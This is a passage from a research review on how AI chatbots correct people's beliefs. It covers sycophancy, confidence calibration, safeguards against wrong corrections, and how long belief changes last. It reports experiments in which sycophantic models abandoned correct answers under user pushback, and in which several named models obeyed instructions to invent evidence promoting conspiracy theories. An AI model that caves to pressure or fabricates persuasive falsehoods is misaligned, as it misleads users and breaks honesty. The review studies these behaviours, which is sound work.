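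*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and the default version had no special instructions. Each version answered questions that invite common misconceptions, then a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer. At the end, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. On a general knowledge test without pressure, all four scored between 53% and 55%.

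Sycophancy undermines correction most directly when a chatbot backs down because a user objects. For example, it may tell the Moon sceptic that the landings happened, then give way when the sceptic disagrees. If it backs down whether or not the objection is any good, its doing so is no evidence that the sceptic is right, but the sceptic may take it as a concession. Biswas and Lin found that users often question chatbots' answers, so many accurate corrections are challenged in this way.

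#### Do people prefer it?

In one of two studies with human participants, 200 people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default version. The sycophantic versions didn't score significantly higher than the default.

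An earlier paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found a similar preference. People rated a sycophantic AI's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic one's and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, seem to contradict this. Their participants found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was instructed to be more sycophantic, but they compared it with a default model that already agreed a lot. The three results are consistent if people dislike an AI that agrees much less than current models do and gain nothing from one that agrees more.

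#### Does it make people harder to correct?

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. People first stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before choosing. The default chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would push people apart. On decisions with a right answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate.

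The more sycophantic version did less to bring people together, but it didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot did. This is probably because both versions mixed flattery with useful information, including some arguments against the person's leaning. In the number puzzle from the first section, by contrast, the AI's examples gave people nothing that contradicted their guess. Batista and Griffiths found that an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions did about as much harm there as one told to confirm people's guesses. Sycophancy seems to do the most harm when it keeps contrary evidence out of the conversation.

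In the policy discussions, people changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of conversations, and the figure hardly varied between the four versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the default. That difference was less certain once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they tested. These policy questions have no agreed right answer, so a loss of confidence isn't necessarily an improvement.

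Naveed and Fain also describe other experiments that found harm. Sycophantic AI made people surer of their own side in personal conflicts and less willing to repair the relationship. In a technical task, it made misconceptions harder for people to correct. So an AI's agreement can make people harder to correct, but an ordinary chatbot doesn't have this effect in every setting.

The best-supported instruction for designers is the accuracy-first one, which told the AI to keep its answer unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. Avoiding the lower ratings is harder, because Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the AI expressed it. Their instructions changed both. Polite wording reduced resistance in the study by Cox and colleagues, so an obvious next trial would combine firm content with polite wording. Telling the AI to be "supportive"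 is riskier, since the mildly sycophantic version had similar instructions and abandoned more correct answers than the default.

### Matching stated confidence to accuracy

Suppose a company's AI gives a confidence figure with each correction. The company collects 400 cases in which the AI contradicted a user, and has experts decide who was right without seeing the AI's figure. The numbers below are invented:

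| Confidence the AI stated | Corrections | Right | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| 80% | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| 60% | 100 | 35 | 35% |

The AI is overconfident at every level, and most so when it claims to be least sure. The company could then proceed as follows:

1. **Use only disagreements.** An AI's accuracy over all its answers is too flattering, as the data from Berger and colleagues showed.
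2. **Collect enough cases.** With 100 corrections and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured figure could easily be 8 percentage points too high or too low. About 250 cases at each level would reduce that to 5 points.
3. **Replace the stated figure with the measured one.** Corrections that the AI calls 95% sure should reach users as "85%". The company should check the new figures on fresh cases, because they may partly reflect chance in the first 400.
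4. **Decide which corrections to withhold.** If people accept right and wrong corrections equally often, and spoiling a right answer is *c* times as bad as fixing a wrong one is good, a correction is worth sending only if its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* at 1, the cut-off is 50%, and the company should withhold the last group. That raises the accuracy of the remaining corrections from 67% to 77%, at the cost of 35 right ones. With *c* at 2, the cut-off is 67%, and only the first group passes.
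5. **Test the wording on readers.** Show people the message and ask how many of 100 such corrections they would expect to be right. If the answer should be 85 and most people say 60, the wording has failed even though the figure is accurate. "When this tool is this sure, it is right about 85 times in 100" leaves less room for other meanings than "85% confident".
6. **Keep the tone the same at every level.** If the AI is warmer when it is surer, or the reverse, readers may respond to the warmth instead of the figure.

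The company should repeat the measurement whenever it changes the model or adds a subject, because a model that is calibrated on tax questions may be overconfident about medicines. The clearest sign of failure is a widening gap between the AI's stated and measured accuracy. An overall average can hide this gap if the AI is overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another.

Other signs appear only in users' behavior. If people accept corrections marked 62% certain as often as those marked 85%, they aren't using the figures. If they accept more wrong corrections as well as more right ones after the display appears, the display has only made them more agreeable, as the highlighted words did. If they open fewer sources for the least certain corrections, they may be taking the figure as proof that someone has already checked them.

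The company can test for sycophancy by taking 100 of the AI's corrections that are known to be right, replying "I don't think so" to each without evidence, and counting how often the AI withdraws the correction or lowers its confidence. When the AI does either, its confidence depends on the user's insistence as well as the evidence, so figures measured before the user replied no longer apply.

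## Helping people refuse corrections that are wrong

Even a well-calibrated AI will send some wrong corrections. If it is right 85 times in 100, people need to refuse the other 15, but they can't identify those 15 from the confidence figure. The debunking experiments described so far barely tested whether people can do this, but a newer set of experiments had an AI argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them.

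### Talking people into a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers admitted only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. Had they instead tried to talk committed believers out of a theory and committed sceptics into one, they would have been comparing groups that differ in much more than that belief. A web-searching model later rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so an AI that promoted a theory was nearly always misleading people.

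In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked for about five minutes to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence for either side. Average belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Belief started at about 55 on a 100-point scale, so it could fall by 55 points but rise by only 45. It moved 22% of the way to the model's position when the model was debunking and 30% when it was promoting, so debunking was no more persuasive by either measure.

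Debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion, which more often produced small shifts. Promotion seems to have persuaded many people that their theory might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to drop theirs almost completely. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

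Participants also liked the AI better when it promoted their theory. They rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI. They also found it more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. However, when Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the AI argued its assigned side, the ratings favored the debunking AI. It is unclear which AI people prefer, but their ratings of the AI that promoted their theory clearly didn't reflect its honesty.

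The new beliefs were easy to reverse. After talking to the promoting AI, people read that it might have used false information, then talked to another model that rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second experiment, one person began 49% sure that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behavior. This rose to 99% after the person talked to the promoting AI and fell to 10% after the correction.

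The laboratory correction came within minutes, along with an admission that the AI might have lied, and the correcting model could read the whole earlier conversation. Few corrections outside a laboratory have these advantages, and someone misled by a chatbot at home may never find out.

### Requiring the AI to use accurate claims

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference. In the second experiment, with 814 people, the standard model raised belief by 11.9 points when promoting and lowered it by 12.9 when debunking. In the third, with 818 people, the researchers no longer let the model invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0.

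The requirement worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was told to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it set out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, promotion was 64% as effective as with the standard model. On a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the overall reduction, and the failures to promote for the rest.

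A chatbot can still use true statements to create a false impression, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, it could truthfully tell the Moon sceptic that NASA seems to have taped over its best recordings of the first landing, and leave out that other copies survive. The share of promoting claims that a fact-checking model rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, yet promotion still had some effect. The instruction also protects users only if the operator includes it.

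Some protection can come from the developer instead. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four models that were then among the most capable available, again with permission to invent evidence:

| Model told to promote the theory | Tried to promote it | Change in belief (points) | Supporting claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
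| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in 15.6%. The table shows that a highly capable model can resist such instructions, though three of the four models didn't. Developers have since released newer models, so these results don't show how current ones behave.

### What people would post

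Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to post it. After conversations that debunked the theory, the share of people willing to post in favor of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share willing to post in favor rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance, and when Gemini promoted it, that share rose by about 4.

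The truth therefore had an advantage in what people would post, but not in what they believed. Debunking had the larger effect on posts even among people whose beliefs had not moved toward the AI's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that may be false, perhaps because it could damage their reputation. Participants did not publish any posts, so the results concern only their intentions.

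### Refusing more is not enough

A guard against wrong corrections that only makes people more suspicious would lead them to refuse right ones too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected advice that was right. A designer therefore needs to know how often people accept right corrections and how often they refuse wrong ones with each guard, and how much time the guard takes.

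### Answering before the AI does

People who work out their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, while people who read the AI's answer first may notice only the details it mentions. But those who answer first may then defend their answer against good advice as well as bad.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with student teachers in China, who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the silence showed a lack of engagement. Each participant saw six recommendations that matched an expert panel's judgment and six that contained an error of this kind. One group answered before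 and after seeing each recommendation, while another saw the recommendation before answering.

When the recommendation was misleading, 53.5% of final answers were right in the group that answered first, compared with 37.3% in the other group. When the recommendation was right, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. The reported interval for that one-point loss runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 3, so the loss may not be trivial.

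The uncertainty matters because most AI advice is right. Based on the observed figures, answering first improves overall accuracy unless the AI is right more than about 94% of the time. If answering first actually lowered accuracy by 12 points when the AI was right, it would stop helping once the AI was right more than 57% of the time.

Answering first didn't take longer in this experiment. The other group spent slightly more time, but its members also had to reread the scenario before their final answer, so the comparison can't show how much time answering first adds by itself.

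People in Costello and colleagues' experiments also described their theory, gave reasons for believing and doubting it, and rated their confidence before talking to the AI, but the AI promoting the theory still persuaded them. Writing down an answer probably helps most when the evidence is in front of the reader, as it was in the classroom scenarios. It protects much less against invented facts that the reader can't check during the conversation.

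In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that showed its verdict only when it disagreed with the user. In one experiment, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. They either saw its verdict alongside the photographs or answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them.

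| Share of all decisions | Verdict shown with the photographs | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| Final answer right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

People were better in both respects at handling the advice they saw, but their final accuracy didn't differ significantly. An AI that appears only when it disagrees with a person can't help with mistakes they both make. In a separate experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could choose when to ask for the AI's verdict. They asked on 26.5% of trials and were more likely to follow advice they had asked for, but their overall accuracy didn't change.

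*First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of user reviews influenced people's opinions most when they read the summary before the reviews. People who read the reviews first often didn't revise their opinion at all. That protects them from a misleading summary, but they may also ignore a good one.

### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's output. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic pauses serve the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three such steps reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

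Later work was less encouraging. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the forcing steps had also made people rely less on the AI when it was right. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. None of the three forcing steps tested reduced the bias introduced by the AI's recommendations.

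The content of the question seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Before seeing the draft, some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

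The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task feel more mentally demanding. Combining them with the "what if" questions was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a designer who asks users which prompt they prefer could choose the wrong one. Even with less over-reliance, participants may also have rejected more good drafts.

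The equivalent for a correction is a short question about an assumption behind it. In the first section's example, an assistant told a user that applications closed on Friday. Before accepting that, the user could answer "Which year's notice would this have to come from?" Answering takes only a few seconds, but if every correction came with a question, users would soon answer without thinking.

### When an explanation helps

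An explanation helps people catch a wrong correction only if checking it is easier than solving the problem themselves. Suppose someone thinks 8,051 is a prime number, and an AI replies that it isn't, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Finding those factors without help would mean trying the 23 primes from 2 to 83, while checking the AI's answer takes one multiplication. If the AI had wrongly given 83 × 97 as the factors of 8,053, the person could spot the mistake from the last digits, since 3 × 7 ends in 1, not 3.

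Suppose a person rightly thinks that 8,051 isn't prime, and the AI insists that it is, because no smaller prime divides it. The explanation is clear and relevant, and would prove the point if it were true. But to find out that it is false, the person has to try one prime after another until they reach 83, which is the same work as solving the problem. Most people would decide some other way, such as by how sure the AI sounds.

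The difference can be written as a comparison of costs. Let *q* be the chance that the correction is right, *V* the value of catching a wrong one, *k* the time it takes to check the explanation, and *s* the time it takes to solve the problem alone, with *V* measured in time as well. An explanation leads a person to check a correction that they would otherwise have accepted unchecked when

$$k < (1-q)V < s$$

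If the AI is wrong in 20% of disagreements and catching an error is worth 10 minutes of the person's time, checking is worth up to 2 minutes. The person should therefore check the factors, since one multiplication might take 30 seconds, but not the claim that nothing divides the number, since 23 divisions at 20 seconds each would take nearly 8 minutes. If checking takes as long as solving, no value of *V* satisfies the condition, and the explanation can only make the correction look better supported.

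*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* proposed this kind of cost-benefit account in 2022. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance across five studies with 731 people only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the US law school admission test, with answers from an AI that was right on six out of ten. When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and found the right answer on 27.5% of the questions it got wrong. When they also saw the AI's written explanations, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. The explanations may have helped because people could check them against the passage.

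Explanations had no detectable benefit on visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. People who read them found the right answer on only 16.2% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong. To check an explanation of how the shapes change across the grid, a reader has to go back through the grid, which is most of what it takes to solve the puzzle. In a smaller study with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy on such puzzles from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation barely changed accuracy (48.8%) but made people more confident.

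The comparison has weaknesses. Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group, and different AI models explained the two kinds of problem. Explanations by human experts also helped much less with the logic questions than the AI's did, so putting an explanation in words isn't enough to make it helpful.

#### Better models and harder mistakes

More capable AI may make explanations less useful for catching errors. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well readers could judge an answer from the justification that came with it. Their score gives equal weight to four situations:

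$$v = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{right, easy}} + v_{\text{right, hard}} + v_{\text{wrong, easy}} + v_{\text{wrong, hard}}\right)$$

Each term is the share of answers that readers judge correctly after seeing the justification. "Right" and "wrong" describe the AI's answer, and "easy" means that a reader could judge it correctly without the justification. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if the AI is right 90% of the time.

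Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Training on people's preferences had a similar effect in one small model. On school arithmetic, readers caught 71.7% of the hard-to-spot wrong answers before the training and 60.2% after. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all justifications more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

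The readers were mostly other AI models, so this is indirect evidence about people. The researchers compared them with 19 students, who judged 83.6% of mathematics answers correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it. The AI models' judgments matched the students' only moderately.

### Linked sources

A link lets people check a correction without relying on the AI's own account. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and explanations together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from an AI that was right half the time.

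| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Time when right (seconds) | Time when wrong (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 63 | 53 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 65 | 63 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 74 | 83 |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78 | 86 |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what a safeguard against wrong answers should do. The links added about 11 seconds on a right answer and 30 on a wrong one, probably because some people had to resolve a conflict between the answer and the source.

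(The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which explains why participants agreed with the AI's wrong answers so often even when nothing came with them.)

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened any of the links, and at least one was opened on about 26% of the questions that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer more often than those who didn't (37.0% compared with 24.2%), but most still answered incorrectly. People chose whether to open the links, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. The same problem affects Liao and Sundar's optional verification button.

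The linked pages in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants wrote that links alone made an answer more credible, so a fabricated or irrelevant link could do harm. Designers can reduce both problems by quoting the sentence that settles the question next to the link and having software confirm that the sentence appears on the page.

### Contradictions

When an answer contradicts itself, readers have a reason to doubt it even without outside knowledge. One wrong answer in Kim and colleagues' experiment stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. They did not take detectably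 longer when there was a contradiction.

These contradictions appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues didn't create them. The questions with contradictory explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would reject a sound correction because it contained one.

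People can also ask the AI again and check whether its answers contradict each other. In a preliminary study, researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT. One was trying to find out whether Tesla had introduced its first car before Dropbox was founded, and noticed that ChatGPT had changed the car's date from 2008 to 2006. After three more rounds of questions, this person reached the right answer.

But asking again rarely helped. When participants repeated their questions in follow-up prompts, they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, partly because some had seen the AI repeat itself, although repeating a mistake adds no evidence for it.

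Software can compare answers more thoroughly. Zhu and colleagues had a model compare its solution to a mathematics problem with alternative solutions, then rewrite its justification to expose any inconsistencies. This made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart, at least for AI readers. The method takes computing time but needs no extra prompting from the reader. For factual questions, the method that worked relied on outside fact-checking.

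### Training

Training could teach people where an AI tends to fail and how to check it. It takes time once, at the start, whereas the other safeguards take time with every correction. However, training has the weakest evidence of all the safeguards, and much of that evidence concerns warnings or experience rather than teaching.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested whether people go on repeating an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants classified tissue samples with an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of sample, then classified more samples without it. A warning about AI error made them less likely to carry over the AI's bias, but such a warning can also make people doubt an AI that is right.

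Mizrak and colleagues found that people who scored higher on AI literacy reported checking AI answers more, though such people may be more careful in general. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade, but that doesn't mean they were better at telling true from false.

Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A one-hour course is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself.

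Practice at answering before seeing an AI's recommendation might have a lasting benefit. About two weeks after the main experiment, Yan gave the student teachers six new scenarios without AI. Those who had answered first got 47.2% right, compared with 40.8% for those who had seen the recommendations first. The difference could be due to chance, and the follow-up didn't test how they would respond to another wrong recommendation. A proper trial of training would give people both right and wrong corrections some weeks after the lesson.

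### Choosing how much checking to ask for

Developers should start by requiring accurate claims, since this takes none of the reader's time, and then consider adding links. Suppose that 85 of an AI's 100 corrections are right, and that the figures from Kim and colleagues' experiment apply. Adding links would then take readers about 24 more minutes over the 100 corrections and give them about seven more right answers. That is roughly three and a half minutes for each extra right answer, which is worth spending on a tax return but not on a pub quiz.

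On the same figures, adding an explanation to the links would lead readers to accept about 5.5 more right corrections and 1.3 more wrong ones. The explanation is therefore worth adding unless accepting a wrong correction is more than about four times as bad as missing a right one, which could easily be true of a wrong drug dose. An explanation that readers can check quickly, such as the multiplication above, should do better than these averages.

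When an AI checks drug doses, the designer could have the pharmacist enter a dose and a reason before seeing the AI's view. If the AI disagrees, it could show the relevant line from the prescribing guide, with a link to the page. The hospital could test this in practice sessions that include some deliberately wrong corrections, telling pharmacists beforehand that some will be wrong and, at the end, which ones were. Live records would contain too few wrong corrections to measure how often pharmacists refuse them. If a pharmacist sees 200 corrections a month and 95% are right, only 10 are wrong.

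## Checking whether the change lasts and holds outside the experiment

Pharmacists in a practice session know someone is testing them, and they answer immediately. Before publicly releasing an AI that corrects people, a company also needs to know whether its corrections work on other beliefs, whether people still hold the new view months later, and what happens when nobody is paying them to listen.

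### Beliefs rooted in prejudice or party

If prejudice or loyalty protects a belief from evidence, antisemitic conspiracy theories should be among the hardest to shift. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed their theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a second talked with the model about working from home, and a third only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments against it.

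The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the conversation about working from home did (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7), about as much as in the earlier experiments on theories about the Moon or the Kennedy assassination. It also lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the bare message did. Participants could tell just as easily from the bare message which answer the researchers hoped for, so a wish to please the researchers probably explains little of that gap. However, a whole conversation may put more pressure on people than one statement does.

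Across all participants, the dialogue made no detectable difference to how favourably people saw Jews. Among the 266 who began with an unfavourable view, it raised favourability by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the unrelated conversation. The dialogue reduced belief less among the people who believed the six theories most strongly, presumably the people a deployer most wants to reach.

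Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested whether AI could correct a belief tied to party. In two experiments before the 2024 US election, 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election talked to an AI that fact-checked their particular claim. One version tailored its information to the person, and another tailored its arguments to the person's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim more than either a control conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. The effects of the two versions didn't differ significantly.

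In those experiments, belief fell most among the strongest deniers, the opposite of the pattern for antisemitic theories. Regression to the mean can produce that result, so a deployer who sees it should compare the drop among the strongest believers with the drop among equally strong believers in the control group.

### Theories about last week's news

A debunking AI usually draws on evidence that people have gathered over years. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested what such an AI can do when little of that evidence exists. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot and injured Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In the first experiment, 472 of the 789 participants believed or half-believed a conspiracy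 theory about the shooting, as did 1,042 of the 1,982 in the second.

Half of the participants argued with Google's Gemini for at least five rounds. A quarter debated with Gemini about whether cats or dogs make better companions, and the rest read a list of 15 checked facts about the shooting, with citations.

| Belief | People analysed | Extra fall compared with an unrelated conversation | Extra fall compared with the other control |
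|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic theories | 1,224 | 13.1 points | 9.3 points (told the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory) |
| The attempt on Trump's life | 472 | 7.0 points | 5.6 points (list of 15 facts) |
| Kirk's killing | 1,042 | 7.5 points | 6.5 points (list of 15 facts) |

The effect on new theories was roughly half as large. This may be partly because the participants who only half believed them had less belief to lose.

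The fact list did only about one point better than the debate about pets. The earlier debunking experiments couldn't show how well a good general article would do, and this result is the closest evidence so far, at least for breaking news. The list described what had happened without addressing anyone's reasons for suspicion, so a general article that addressed the most popular theories might do better.

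After the Trump shooting, investigators had found no manifesto and no clear motive, so the AI spent less of its text on evidence and reasoning than in conversations about older theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. After Kirk's killing, when more was known about the gunman, its arguments looked much like those against older theories.

When an AI can say little more than that no evidence of a plot has appeared, a modest drop in belief may be the right one. Suppose a person is 65% sure there was a plot, and that a real plot would have a one in five chance of leaving public evidence within a week. By the formula in the first section, a week without evidence should lower their confidence only to about 60%. A company that tuned its AI to produce a larger drop could be talking people out of suspicions that later prove correct. Costello and colleagues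 acknowledge that some unfolding events may be real conspiracies, but neither experiment included one.

### Asking again after a month

In the first debunking experiments, the fall in belief was still there two months later. Rabb and colleagues found that the fall in belief in antisemitic theories had faded more after five to six weeks, when 896 of the 1,224 participants answered a follow-up. In the group that had the debunking dialogue, average belief was 82.3 before it, 67.4 straight after it and 70.3 at the follow-up.

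On those figures, 80% of the drop remained. But the researchers also calculated how well each person's immediate change predicted their later change, and by that measure only 49% of the effect remained. Most of the discrepancy comes from the control group, whose belief had also fallen by the follow-up, as regression to the mean would predict. The conversation therefore can't have caused all of the later drop in the debunked group.

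The remaining effect is about 6 points, or 49% of the original 13.1. If everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their old belief, the average would be closer to 5. A deployer that followed up with its own users but had no control group would see only the 80% figure.

Changes in political opinion fade at a similar rate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that, in a follow-up to one of the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month.

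If a correction is meant to change what people do, a follow-up should also record their behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behavior, so these conversations can change more than answers on a rating scale. But if the message that changes ratings most differs from the one that changes behavior most, a company that tests only ratings will pick the wrong message.

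### Judging the next claim without help

A correction would be worth much more if it also helped people with the next false claim they met. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a second gunman hiding on his property, and Costello and colleagues surveyed their earlier participants about it. Among the 270 believers who answered, those who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would be hidden from most people. (Halving the odds doesn't halve the number of people. If 60% of the control group thought so, it would mean about 43% of the debunked group.)

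The researchers repeated the test after Kirk's killing with a larger group, and this time registered their analysis in advance. About a month after the conversation, 872 believers answered questions about a recent attack on a church in Michigan. The debunking dialogue had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about the attack. The estimated change was a fall of 0.5 points, with a plausible range from a 3.3-point fall to a 2.4-point rise. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and could be due to chance. The second test deserves more weight, so any carry-over is probably small.

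A person can believe fewer conspiracy theories by doubting everything, so believing fewer isn't a skill in itself. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) used true items as well as false ones in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. In each of three sessions over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot argued with people who had answered wrongly and supported those who had answered correctly.

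People judged items 21% more accurately with the AI's help. But when they judged new items alone straight after the conversations, they did 15.3% worse in week 4 than in week 0, particularly at spotting fakes. This drop could mean that the AI eroded their ability, and the researchers warn that this may happen.

The evidence that using the AI weakened people's own skill is thin. All 67 people used the AI, so boredom or harder items in the later sessions could also have lowered their scores. Each person also judged only four new items alone per session. People's unaided accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the AI, didn't change significantly over the month. If they had lost a skill, that accuracy should have fallen too. They may have put less effort into the last few items after the AI had done the work on the earlier ones.

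The lack of improvement is the more reliable finding. After a month of practice with an AI that gave reasons, participants showed no sign of having learned to do without it. The researchers had also removed every item that the AI got wrong in a preliminary check, so participants had little reason to practise checking its answers.

Advice can also change what people do without teaching them much. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), some of about 4,000 Americans had up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant, which generally recommended cutting back. Its advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. A deployer that promises to make users better at spotting falsehoods should test them on new true and false items with the AI switched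 off, and compare them with people who never had the AI.

### What users do with answers in ordinary conversations

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to talk to an AI for money. Biswas and Lin instead studied records of people using chatbots for their own purposes. They collected 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations, each pair consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some users had shared their conversations publicly, and others had agreed to let researchers collect them.

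Users questioned or disputed 30.3% of the checkable answers in the public conversations and 25.2% in the others. These challenges were concentrated in some conversations, so a typical user challenged the AI less often than the averages suggest. Answers that expressed uncertainty drew more questions and more objections. In technical help, they drew questions more than objections. Users were more likely to object when the AI refused a request for information.

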